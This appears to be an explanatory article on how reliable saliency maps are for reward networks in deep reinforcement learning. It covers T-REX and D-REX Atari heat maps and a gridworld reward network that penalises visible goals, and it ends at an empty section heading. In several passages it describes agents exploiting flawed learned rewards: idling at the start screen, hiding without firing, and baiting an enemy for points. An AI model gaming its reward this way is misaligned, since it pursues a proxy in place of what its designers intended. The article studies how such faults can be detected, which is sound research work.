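# How reliable are saliency maps for explaining reward networks in deep reinforcement learning?

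## Reward networks, saliency maps and what it means for a map to be reliable

A saliency map is a heat map over a neural network's input that scores each part by its influence on the network's output. Researchers made early versions for networks that classify photographs. They have since applied the maps in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to act by trial and error. There, they have used them on the networks that choose actions and, much less often, on reward networks, which score the results of those actions. A reward network sets the goal an agent will pursue, so a misleading map of it could hide a wrong goal.

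### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes how the agent receives a set of information called the state, takes an action, arrives in a new state and gets a reward, which is a single number. Each cycle is a transition, written $(s, a, s')$ for the old state, the action and the new state. The return is the total reward over an episode. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

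In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks in a wall. The state is the last few frames of the screen, and the actions are paddle movements. The agent receives a numerical reward when a brick breaks. This is the true reward because the game's own code supplies it.

Many tasks have no such code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues instead train a second neural network on human judgements and use its output as the reward. The reward network for Atari takes four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, passes these 28,224 values through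 several layers of learned weights, and outputs one number.

Such a network can fit its training data and still be wrong. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, adapt an example in which a dashboard indicator lights up whenever a human driver brakes. A network trained on this driver may assign reward to braking when the indicator is on, although the light has nothing to do with why the driver brakes. The light is a spurious cue, meaning one that correlates with reward in the data but does not cause it.

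A wrong objective may be easier to find in the reward network than in the trained policy that pursues it. Michaud and colleagues argue that an agent's objective may be simple even when its means of achieving it are complex, much as a passenger can predict that a friend will reach the airport without predicting any of the turns. They expect the advantage of studying the reward network to grow as agents become more capable.

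That is an expectation rather than a measured result. They also have a more practical reason, which is that when a trained agent fails, its behaviour often doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or training found a poor policy for a good reward.

### Two ways to train a reward network

Regression is the simpler method, and it needs a task that already has a true reward. The experimenter lets a competent policy play, records each transition with its true reward, and adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are close to the recorded rewards. A common measure of error is the squared difference, so if a transition earned 1 and the network outputs 0.7, the error is 0.09.

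Nobody would need a network trained this way to do a job, since the true reward is already there. It is useful as a test bed, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Michaud and colleagues used regression for exactly this purpose and expected it to give more accurate rewards than human data, which are often noisy and biased. A fault that appears under regression is thus a fault under fairly kind conditions. (Not kind in every respect: their transitions came from an expert's play, which probably leaves out many of the ways to fail.)

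The other route uses preferences between trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a person, or a program standing in for one, looks at two of them and picks the better. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues these were video clips of one to two seconds. The network assigns a reward to every step, and the sum over a clip is the clip's score. A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

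$$P(\tau_B \succ \tau_A) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_B)}{\exp R(\tau_A) + \exp R(\tau_B)}, \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} R(s,a)$$

The left side is the probability that the person prefers trajectory $\tau_B$ to trajectory $\tau_A$. Suppose the network's rewards add up to 3 for $\tau_B$ and 1 for $\tau_A$. The formula gives $e^3/(e^1+e^3)$, or about 0.88. The penalty is $-\log 0.88 \approx 0.13$ if the person chose $\tau_B$. If they chose $\tau_A$, it is about 2.13, and training shifts the weights to narrow or reverse the gap between the two totals. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

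Preference training usually runs in a loop, which *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) splits into four phases: the current policy produces trajectories, a labeller compares pairs of them, the reward network fits the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley-Terry approach the canonical way to build a reward model. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) still uses it, alongside a variant that ranks more than two items, to train a simulated robotic arm.

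Preference data constrain a reward network less than regression data do. Each label applies to a pair of clips rather than a single step, and constrains only the difference between their summed rewards, so the network can spread reward over the steps of a clip in many ways. Adding the same constant to every step of two equally long clips leaves the predicted preference probability unchanged. Christiano and colleagues also treat the scale of the output as arbitrary, and rescale it to a standard deviation of 0.05 for Atari. Doubling all of a network's outputs doubles every gradient in its map, so a brighter map for one reward network than for another is not evidence of a stronger dependence on the input.

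### Gradient saliency

One of the two main kinds of map uses calculus. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented it for image classifiers, and Michaud and colleagues carried it over to reward networks. For a reward network $R$ and one particular transition, gradient saliency is the derivative

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial (s, a, s')}$$

which holds one number for every input value. The number is the rate at which $R$ changes when that value moves a very little and all the others stay put. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the reward by 0.02, the derivative at that pixel is about 2. The map usually shows only the size of the number and drops its sign.

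Since $s$ and $s'$ may both be images, the map can have two halves, one for the image before the action and one for the image after it. If the network's output depends only on the later image, the first half will be blank. Some reward networks leave out the action or take only $s'$, and the derivative then covers only the remaining inputs. The method takes little computation because a single backward pass through the network gives the whole map.

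The derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, so it can miss a feature's larger effect. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, nearly its whole range, but by $x = 1$ the curve has flattened and the derivative is only 0.034. They call this saturation, because the feature produced almost all of the change in output but its score is close to zero. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, raise another objection. Altering a game frame in the direction of the gradient tends to give an image unlike any real frame, so a bright pixel may reflect how the network responds to images that never occur in the game.

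### Occlusion maps

An occlusion map uses a visible change instead of a very small one. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of a photograph and recorded how a classifier's output changed. For a reward network, the procedure is as follows.

1. Feed the original image to the network and note $R$.
2. Choose a location, and blur or cover the region around it.
3. Feed in the altered image and note the new $R$.
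4. Record the size of the change as the score of that location.
5. Restore the original image, move to the next location and repeat until the scores cover the whole frame.

Greydanus and colleagues developed the version that matters most for Atari. They mix the original frame with a blurred copy, using a bell-shaped mask so that the blur is strongest at the chosen location and fades with distance. They do this at every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 by 80 frame needs 256 altered images instead of 6,400. When the network outputs a single number, the score for a location is half the squared change in that number. Squaring exaggerates contrast, because a location where blurring changes the output twice as much gets four times the score.

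They chose a blur because a plain grey square adds information to the image through its edges and colour. They remark that a grey square might raise a classifier's confidence that the picture contains an elephant. Blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain. However, a blur is a narrower test, because it does not change a patch of flat colour and cannot show what would happen if an object vanished or a second one appeared.

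The size of the patch also matters. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the number of features removed at once strongly influences the result. Sarpong and Commey raise a concern about every method in this family. The network never trained on half-blurred frames, so its output may jump because the image is unfamiliar rather than because something important was removed.

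Michaud and colleagues use gradients in environments where each pixel has its own meaning, such as a small grid, and occlusion where the relevant objects fill blocks of neighbouring pixels. They also tried four more elaborate methods, but these performed poorly in their setting.

### Two inputs that carry the same information

Gradient and occlusion maps share a blind spot, and it takes only two inputs to show it. The example goes back to a small network drawn by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Let the reward be

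$$R = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

so that the two inputs add up, but the total can never exceed 1. Now take the point where both inputs equal 1.

| What one does to the input | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $R$ | Change in $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Lower $x_1$ slightly | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cover $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cover $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cover both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

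The sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change to either input doesn't change the reward and the gradient is zero for both. Covering one input has no effect either, because the other is enough for the full reward. Both maps are therefore blank, even though the network uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ and nothing else.

The same network gives a good map at some other input values. At $x_1 = x_2 = 0.4$, the reward is 0.8, the gradient is 1 for each input, and covering either one lowers the reward by 0.4. At values in between, the map can be lopsided. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, covering the larger input lowers the reward by 0.5 and covering the smaller one does not change it, so the map shows only the larger input.

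An image often contains two cues to the same reward. Just after a hit in Breakout, a brick has gone and the ball has changed direction, and either fact might be enough to predict the point. This is worrying when one cue is genuine and the other is spurious. Let $x_1$ be the event that earns the reward and $x_2$ something that merely accompanies it during training, like the light on the dashboard. Suppose the network outputs the full reward of 1 when either is present. An inspector who covers $x_2$ while $x_1$ is visible sees no change in the output and may conclude that the network ignores $x_2$. If the agent then reaches a situation where $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the network still outputs 1, although the agent has not earned the reward.

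Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, built a situation of this kind in a real image classifier. They generated pairs of patches, either of which alone gave the same output as both together, and measured whether nine map methods shared the credit between them. If a method shares the credit, its scores for the two patches should rise and fall together. Extremal perturbation, which searches for the smallest region sufficient to keep the output, had a correlation of −0.68 because it tended to credit one patch and not the other. The plain gradient reached 0.31. But in a separate test the gradient also gave high scores to a patch that had no effect on the output, so a score on both patches may mean only that the method scores everything.

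Covering regions in pairs is a partial remedy, but a single frame with 256 locations has 32,640 pairs. Another is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. From $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input gets 0.5, which seems right. If the path starts at $(0, 1)$ instead, $x_1$ gets 0. The result therefore depends on which reference input the user chooses to represent the absence of a feature. Integrated gradients was also one of the four methods that Michaud and colleagues could not get to work well on reward networks.

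### How a reward network differs from a policy network

Most of what researchers know about saliency maps in reinforcement learning comes from studying policy networks. A policy network scores every available action, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues blur one location at a time and add up the squared changes in all the action scores to get one number for that location. If blurring a region raises every action's score by the same amount, the region shows up in the map even though the probabilities, and therefore the agent's behaviour, stay the same.

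They also map the value estimate, a second output of their agents. Like a reward, this estimate is a single number, but it predicts all the reward the agent will collect from now on, so an enemy that will matter in ten seconds can rightly affect it.

A reward network outputs a single scalar for a single step. It does not choose among actions or add up future rewards, and often only a few things in the image should affect its output. In the games and simulations used for research, the experimenter can identify those things by looking up the true reward. However, a policy's map can be checked by seeing whether a blur changes the agent's action, while a fall in reward from 0.9 to 0.7 can't be tested this way until somebody trains a policy on that reward.

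### Three questions about a map

"Reliable" can mean at least three things here, and a map may pass on one count and fail on another.

A saliency map is faithful if it marks the inputs that the network's output depends on, and no others. Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which Sarpong and Commey describe as agreement with what a human would point to. A map centred on the ball in Breakout looks right to any player, but that is no evidence of faithfulness, because the network may use something a player would never think of. Researchers can test faithfulness fairly directly by altering inputs. They can also rule out some bad methods by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and checking whether the map changes. The blank map of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ correctly shows that changing either input alone has no effect, but it wrongly suggests that the output depends on neither.

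Even a faithful saliency map can show which features matter to a reward network without showing the rule the network computes. For example, $R = x$ rewards the presence of a feature and $R = 1 - x$ rewards its absence. Their gradients are 1 and −1, which look identical in a map that shows only magnitude, and covering the feature changes both outputs by the same amount. Identifying the rule requires a counterfactual test, which means feeding the network an input deliberately altered so that the candidate rules give different outputs. Setting $x$ to 0 is enough here, since the first network then outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Michaud and colleagues use maps to suggest hypotheses and altered inputs to test them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen had reached a similar view of saliency maps for Atari agents in 2020, calling them exploratory rather than explanatory.

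This question is hard to settle in general because nobody knows the true mechanism of a large trained network. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that a map can then be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell". They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can pass through, so that researchers can check map methods against a mechanism that is known exactly. However, a method that passed this test on the console could still fail on a learned reward.

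Designers most want to know whether a map predicts what a policy trained on the reward will do, and this is what the map is least able to show. Its scores grow with the change in the network's output, but the size of that change doesn't determine the effect on the policy. Michaud and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a large positive constant has no effect on the policy, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it substantially. If those rewards are 1.00 and 0.99, the swap changes each output by only 0.01.

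Preference training adds its own difficulty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that the network learns to compare trajectories but is then used to train an agent, and that this mismatch may lead to poor policies. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for a network that makes few errors on held-out comparisons but still produces bad behaviour when a policy optimises it. Training the policy moves the agent into states that the comparisons never covered, so even a faithful saliency map made on the old data describes the network's output in states the agent no longer visits.

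## Heat maps offered as evidence that Atari reward networks learned the game

Two papers from 2019 offered saliency maps as evidence that a reward network had learned what matters in an Atari game. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called T-REX, and *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) extended it as D-REX. Both methods learn a reward from mediocre play and then train a policy on it, aiming to outplay the examples. Both papers also report the policies' scores, so readers can check whether the rewards with sensible-looking maps produced policies that scored well.

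### Learning a reward from ranked play

T-REX starts from 12 recordings of a game, ordered from worst to best. To make them, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, saved copies of it at intervals, recorded the copies' play and ranked the recordings by true score. Most of the play was poor. The best Breakout recording scored 32 points, and the best Pong recording lost by 6 points.

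Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, so the training set consists of 6,000 pairs of snippets cut from them, each snippet 50 to 100 observations long. The snippet from the higher-ranked recording is labeled as better, and the network learns from these labels through the Bradley-Terry formula. The network takes a stack of four frames as input. It has four convolutional layers, each of which slides 16 small learned filters across the image, followed by a layer of 64 units and a single output number. A policy then trains for 50 million frames with that number as its reward.

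The snippet from the better recording never starts earlier in its game than the snippet it is paired with. Brown and colleagues found this worked better than cutting snippets at random, and suggest that it encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses. It probably also gives the network a shortcut, because anything on the screen that changes steadily with time helps predict the label, whether or not it earns points.

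D-REX does not require anyone to rank the recordings. It trains a policy to copy ten unranked recordings, then has that policy play 20 new games at each of five noise levels, with 2% to 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. The method assumes that less noise means better play, so it ranks the resulting 100 recordings by noise level. The rest of the method follows T-REX.

### Displays hidden from the network

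An Atari screen usually shows the score, so a network could rank two snippets by the score alone. Brown and colleagues wanted to prevent this, because the network might just recognise the number of digits. They covered the score and the number of lives in every game before training.

They also hid other displays in some games. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and rescues divers, they hid the oxygen meter and the count of divers found. In Beam Rider they hid the sector number and the number of enemy ships left, and in Hero the power level and inventory. In Enduro, a car race, they hid the lower half of the dashboard because it shows the car's position. D-REX uses the same masks, and its paper describes everything under them as "reward-related information".

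Masking the score was sensible, since Michaud and colleagues later found that a Seaquest network trained with the score visible relied on it. But masking only removes the shortcuts that researchers anticipate.

### How the maps work

The maps are occlusion maps. The program moves a 3 by 3 pixel square, filled with the game's usual background colour, across each of the four frames one pixel at a time and records the absolute change in predicted reward at each position. A pixel's brightness is the sum of the changes recorded while the square covered it, which happens nine times for any pixel away from the edge. The square has 6,724 possible positions in an 84 by 84 frame, so a stack of four frames requires about 27,000 altered inputs.

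Both papers credit the method to Greydanus and colleagues, but they replace the blur with a flat colour. Background colour adds fewer false edges than grey would, because it adds none on empty parts of the screen. Covering a patch of plain background with it still leaves the image unchanged, as blurring does, so the network's output cannot change, whatever its weights.

Pong has a ball and two paddles on a plain field, so this method can highlight only those objects and whatever lies around the edge of the field. A network with random weights would also produce a map confined to these areas. The method therefore almost guarantees that a Pong map will mark the ball and paddles, and only their relative brightness carries information about the network.

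In Breakout, covering part of the wall with a square of background colour looks like removing a bit of brick. This makes the map unusually easy to interpret, because it shows how much that removal changes the reward. But the map uses the absolute value of the change, so it doesn't show whether the reward rises or falls, which is the most useful information.

### The maps beside the scores

Brown and colleagues drew favourable conclusions from their heat maps. The T-REX paper suggests that the networks "are learning relevant features of the reward function". The D-REX paper goes further and treats its maps as evidence of "semantically meaningful features that are highly correlated with the ground truth reward".

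Neither paper compares the maps with the results game by game. The table below does so for T-REX, using the descriptions in the captions. Policy scores are averages over 30 games for the best of three training runs. The last column covers a separate check. Brown and colleagues added up the predicted reward over whole recorded games, including games much better than the demonstrations, and plotted the totals against the true scores. This check is a fairer test of a reward network than policy scores because it does not depend on how well a policy trained.

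| Game | What the map marks | Best demonstration | Policy trained on the learned reward | Predicted totals follow true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Enemy ships, shots | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | Yes |
| Breakout | Remaining bricks, some ball and paddle | 32 | 221.3 | Yes |
| Enduro | Player's car, roadsides, other cars, odometer | 84 | 586.8 | Yes |
| Seaquest | Submarine, nearby enemies | 600 | 747.3 | Yes |
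| Space Invaders | Barriers, aliens | 600 | 1,032.5 | Yes |
| Pong | Ball, some paddles | −6 | −2.0 | Less well |
| Hero | Character, explosion, walls | 13,235 | 0 | Less well |
| Q\*bert | Stairs, with no clear meaning | 800 | 32,345.8 | Less well |

Seven of the eight games have a map that marks plausible objects, but the predicted totals followed the true scores in only five of those seven. The exceptions are Pong and Hero, whose maps look about as sensible as those in the first five rows. Someone who ignored the maps and trusted every network would have been right in five of the eight games. Relying on the maps was therefore slightly more accurate, but eight games are too few to put any weight on the difference.

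Hero shows the clearest mismatch between a plausible heat map and a poor result. The player moves through a maze, blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. In the frame with the lowest predicted reward, a bomb kills the character and leaves the wall standing. The map marks the character, the explosion and the wall, which all seem highly relevant. But the policy trained on this reward scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation by the reward and to the game's complexity. The weaker match between predicted and true total rewards suggests that the reward was at least part of the problem, though a policy can also fail with a good reward.

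In Pong the map marks the ball and paddles, but the network had learned the wrong rule. Brown and colleagues report that it overfitted to the demonstrations and gave the most reward to long games without a clear winner. This is understandable, because the demonstrations were all losses, and a player who loses narrowly usually keeps the game going longer than one who loses 21 to 0. A network that rewards winning points and one that rewards keeping the ball in play both have to use the ball's position, so even perfectly faithful maps of the two would look much the same. The policy still improved slightly on its demonstrations, from −6 to −2.0. D-REX learned from better Pong players, with a best score of 14, but its policy scored only −9.5. Its map also marks the ball and paddles, along with what the caption calls "artifacts outside the playing field".

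In Q\*bert, Brown and colleagues could attach no meaning to the map in either paper, and the T-REX predictions followed the true scores poorly, yet the policy scored about 40 times as much as the best demonstration. They found that the policy could repeatedly make an enemy called Coily jump off the edge of the platform, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained. *Back to Basics* (2018) had already described agents that bait an enemy in this way under the true reward. The agent jumps off when the enemy is beside it and loses a life, but the kill earns enough points to regain the life. When Brown and colleagues replaced the true rankings with noisier human ones, of which about 76% were correct, the Q\*bert score roughly doubled to 66,082. Because the score rose when the labels got worse, it is poor evidence about what the reward network learned, so Q\*bert should not count as a case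 where the reward was good despite an unreadable map.

### Cues that the maps brought up

The Enduro map marks the odometer, which was in the part of the dashboard that Brown and colleagues left visible. (The D-REX caption mentions the speedometer instead, and may mean the same area.) The Enduro network trained on thinned-out recordings of nearly whole races, because short snippets had not produced a policy that could score. Over that length, a car that passes more rivals has usually travelled further, so the network could easily have used the odometer as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues had hidden the race position for this sort of reason.

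The odometer finding is arguably the most useful result from any of the maps, because it raises a specific suspicion that is easy to test. One could change the digits without changing the road, or cover the odometer and train again. Neither paper reports trying either test. The policy did well, at 586.8 against 84, so the network presumably didn't rely on the odometer in a way that ruined the reward, but the score doesn't show how much of the reward came from the odometer.

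Breakout has a similar ambiguity. The map puts most of its weight on the remaining bricks, which fits a network that detects hits, as it should, but also fits one that measures how much of the wall has gone. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) trained a different kind of reward model on the T-REX preference data. It is a small tree that sorts each input left or right a few times before assigning a reward, so they could look at which frames went each way. The tree rewarded missing bricks, and they found no sign that it recognised hits. The T-REX network may have learned something different. Still, the T-REX frame with the highest predicted reward has many bricks missing and the one with the lowest has the wall intact, as one would expect if the network had learned the same rule.

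### A reward for staying alive

The D-REX paper also cites its maps as evidence that D-REX rewards more than long games. This was a concern because both methods convert each predicted reward to a number between 0 and 1 before training the policy on it. Every step therefore earns something, and an agent might do well in many games just by surviving. The maps supplement a test in which Brown and colleagues trained agents on a constant reward of 1 per step. D-REX beat this constant reward in six of seven games, losing only in Pong.

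The comparison of scores is good evidence in two of the games. The constant reward earned 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where an agent can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, while D-REX earned 247.9 and 801. The margin is smaller elsewhere. In Q\*bert, the constant reward scored 17,073.75, against 22,543.8 for D-REX. The constant reward also beat the best demonstration in Q\*bert, Beam Rider and Breakout, even though its map is blank because it doesn't depend on any pixel.

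The maps cannot settle the matter, for a simple reason. Suppose the reward for a state is $f(s) + c$, where $c$ is the same everywhere. Covering part of the image changes $f$ and leaves $c$ as it was, so $c$ cancels when the program subtracts one output from the other. It disappears from a gradient too. But over an episode of $T$ steps the agent collects

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f(s_t)+c\bigr)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(s_t)+cT$$

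and if $c$ is positive, the agent gains by making $T$ larger. Preference training does not fix $c$ either when the two snippets in a pair are equally long, as they are in T-REX for every game except Enduro.

Brown and colleagues found that without extra precautions the D-REX reward often gave a small reward for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen to collect it. They fixed this by adding recordings of an agent that does nothing and ranking them last. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) reports figures for a related method trained on the same 12 T-REX demonstrations. In Beam Rider, a policy that never acts had a predicted return of 102.5 and a true score of 0, while a policy with a true score of 2,586.7 had a predicted return of 57.6. The idle policy's predicted reward was about 0.001 per step, against 0.019 for the other policy,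 but its episode lasted 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out.

When Kalra and Brown retrained T-REX on Beam Rider with a different training algorithm, the agents moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive there without ever firing. The 2019 heat map for this game marks enemy ships and shots, which an agent needs to track both to attack and to hide. Kalra and Brown write that they could not have diagnosed the fault from the T-REX network before training a policy. They had not tried heat maps for this because they judged that the earlier ones had "mixed results".

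### Checks that were missing

Neither paper tested an idea suggested by a map by giving the reward network an altered game state. In Pong, for example, one could take a single frame, place the ball just behind the opponent's paddle and then just behind the player's, and compare the two predicted rewards. They would be very different if the network had learned to reward winning.

Neither paper showed a map from a network with random weights, which would have shown how much of each picture came from the background-coloured square and the screen's layout.

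The papers also show maps for only two inputs per game, those with the highest and lowest predicted reward, while nearly all the inputs an agent sees fall between them. These extremes can be unusual. In Space Invaders, T-REX predicted the highest reward for a screen on which every alien was dead, a point no demonstration had reached. The map for that screen marks the barriers. The predicted reward was most likely high because the aliens were gone, but an occlusion map can't mark something that isn't in the picture.

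A later T-REX paper, *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020), used maps in much the same way. It added a penalty during training when the reward network ignored places where human players look, which raised the policy's score in 15 of 20 games. Blur maps for one Breakout example showed that the new network focused on the ball and the plain T-REX network did not. The higher scores are evidence for the penalty, but they don't establish that focusing on the ball was the reason, because nobody moved or removed the ball to see how the reward changed. When Atrey, Clary and Jensen surveyed research on saliency maps for agents, they found that such claims were often left untested.

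In December 2020, Michaud and colleagues described their study as, to the best of their knowledge, the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. The T-REX and D-REX papers had included heat maps more than a year earlier, and Michaud and colleagues cite the T-REX paper. They added the counterfactual test that Brown and colleagues had left out.

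## A gridworld reward network that looks for a missing goal

Michaud and colleagues began with a gridworld small enough to check by eye. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block and 0 otherwise. Each observation is an 11 by 11 pixel greyscale image. In the CoinFlipGoal version, the goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right at the start of each episode.

The reward network takes two such images, $s$ from before the action and $s'$ from after it, and outputs a single reward $R(s, s')$. Michaud and colleagues trained it by regression on transitions from an expert policy. Its outputs closely matched the true reward on CoinFlipGoal transitions, so an ordinary check of prediction error would not have revealed a problem.

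### From the map to a hypothesis

The environment's own code locates the goal in $s$ and gives a reward of 1 if the agent is standing there in $s'$. It can't locate the goal from $s'$ alone, because the agent hides the goal when standing on it.

A network that computed the reward this way would respond to changes in either image. Michaud and colleagues made gradient maps for six transitions and found far larger gradients in $s'$ than in $s$. This surprised them, and they guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in $s'$ and 1 otherwise.

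The guess makes sense because CoinFlipGoal has exactly one goal, which disappears from view only when the agent covers it. A little arithmetic shows why the network could do without $s$. Let $n(s)$ be the number of goal blocks visible in $s$. For an agent that is not already on a goal, the true reward is the number of goals that its move hides:

$$R_{\text{true}} = n(s) - n(s')$$

When $s$ shows exactly one goal, this becomes $1 - n(s')$, which doesn't depend on the first image. Training on this data therefore did little to make the network use that image.

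However, another rule could also explain the map. The network might give a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in the top left or bottom right corner. That rule also needs only $s'$, and it would fit most of an expert's transitions, since an expert heading for the goal has little reason to visit the empty corner. The map also couldn't show whether a visible goal raised or lowered the reward, because it displayed only the size of each gradient.

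Gradients have one advantage over occlusion for a network like this. When the agent is on the goal, the goal is missing from $s'$, and blurring an empty patch changes nothing. A gradient can still be large at an empty pixel, because it measures how the network's output would respond to a small change in that pixel.

### Three hand-made inputs

Michaud and colleagues then built transitions that never occur in CoinFlipGoal and fed them to the network. The table compares the network's outputs with the true reward, their guess, and the formula $1 - n(s')$ above.

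| Hand-made input | True reward | Guessed rule | $1 - n(s')$ | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent covers one | 1 | 0 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals ($k$), agent covers one | 1 | 0 | $2 - k$ | Large negative number |

The network predicted the wrong reward in all three cases. The input with two goals also rules out the corner rule, which would have given an agent in a corner a reward of 1.

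The guess was not quite right, since it predicted 0 for the input with many goals and the network's output was negative. Michaud and colleagues revised their description, concluding that the network gives negative reward for the presence of goals instead of positive reward for their absence. The formula $1 - n(s')$ fits all three inputs, at least roughly. But most of the extra goals were in places where none had appeared during training, so the size of the negative output is probably weak evidence of how the network behaves in more ordinary situations.

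The saliency map showed that the network depended mainly on the second image, which was enough to cast doubt on whether it had learned the true rule. Only the hand-made inputs showed that a missing goal produces a high reward and that additional goals push the output below zero.

One part of the hypothesis, that the network ignores $s$, still rests on the saliency map. The map shows a small gradient for $s$, but a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Each hand-made input changed the goals in both $s$ and $s'$, so none of them tested whether $s$ has any effect by itself. A direct test would keep $s'$ fixed and alter only $s$.

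This kind of test is easy in a gridworld, where a person can add a goal by editing one pixel, but in an Atari game it usually requires changing the game's state.

### Different outputs, similar policies

A network that treats visible goals as a bad sign should be in trouble when there are two of them. To find out, Michaud and colleagues built an environment called TwoGoals, which has a goal in both corners and the same true reward as before. They kept the reward network trained on CoinFlipGoal. When the agent reached a goal, the network now output about 0 instead of 1. Everywhere else it output slightly negative values instead of 0. (The formula $1 - n(s')$ gives −1 there, so it is only an approximation of what the network does.)

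They then trained policies on the learned reward and on the true reward, and evaluated both on the true reward. The returns were almost identical in TwoGoals and in CoinFlipGoal. The published confidence intervals reflect only the limited number of evaluation episodes, not variation between training runs.

A simplified version of the network's outputs explains why the policies were so similar. Suppose the learned reward in TwoGoals is exactly 0 on a goal and $-c$ elsewhere, where $c$ is a small positive number. Then

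$$R_{\text{learned}} = c\,R_{\text{true}} - c$$

because a true reward of 1 gives $c - c = 0$ and a true reward of 0 gives $-c$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the returns are related by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{\text{learned}} = c\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{\text{true}} - cT$$

If $c = 0.1$ and every episode lasts 20 steps, with each step on a goal earning a true reward of 1, a policy that spends 12 steps on a goal has a true return of 12 and a learned return of −0.8. A policy that spends 5 steps there has a true return of 5 and a learned return of −1.5. The learned reward shrinks the gap between them from 7 to 0.7 and makes both returns negative, but the first policy still has the higher return. Every other pair of policies also keeps its order, because multiplying by $c$ preserves the ranking and every policy loses the same $cT$.

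### Episodes that end at the goal

The argument depends on $T$ being the same whatever the agent does. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) state the condition more exactly: adding a constant leaves the best policies unchanged if, for each state, all possible trajectories from that state have the same length.

If the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, the condition fails, but this does no harm here. An agent that arrives on step 5 gets −0.1 for each of the first four steps, for a learned return of −0.4. One that arrives on step 15 gets −1.4, and one that wanders for all 20 steps gets −2. The best policy still goes to the goal, and now gets there as quickly as possible. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones (no discounting), the true reward gives 1 to both agents that arrive.

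It would be different if the episode could also end another way, such as by falling into a pit. If the pit were two steps away and the goal ten, the total learned reward would be −0.2 for falling into the pit and −0.9 for walking to the goal. The best policy under the learned reward would then be to jump into the pit, even though the true return is 0 for the pit and 1 for the goal.

A positive constant causes the opposite problem. Knox and colleagues describe a gridworld in which the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. If the reward per step changes to +1, every optimal policy avoids the goal, because reaching it would stop the rewards. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, isolates this difference in two tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or leave early for a final state. Each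 step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other.

The constant cancels out of every saliency map, as the survival bonus does in D-REX, so a map of the TwoGoals reward would look the same whether the constant was harmless or led the agent into a pit.

A policy's score can also be a misleading way to judge a reward network. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, an agent can solve two popular test tasks as long as the learned reward has the right sign. One is MountainCar, where the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. A reward of −1 for every step would be enough to train a good policy, even though that reward's saliency map would be blank. By default, the library stops with an error if someone runs its main reward-learning methods on a task where episodes vary in length.

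### Small changes that do matter

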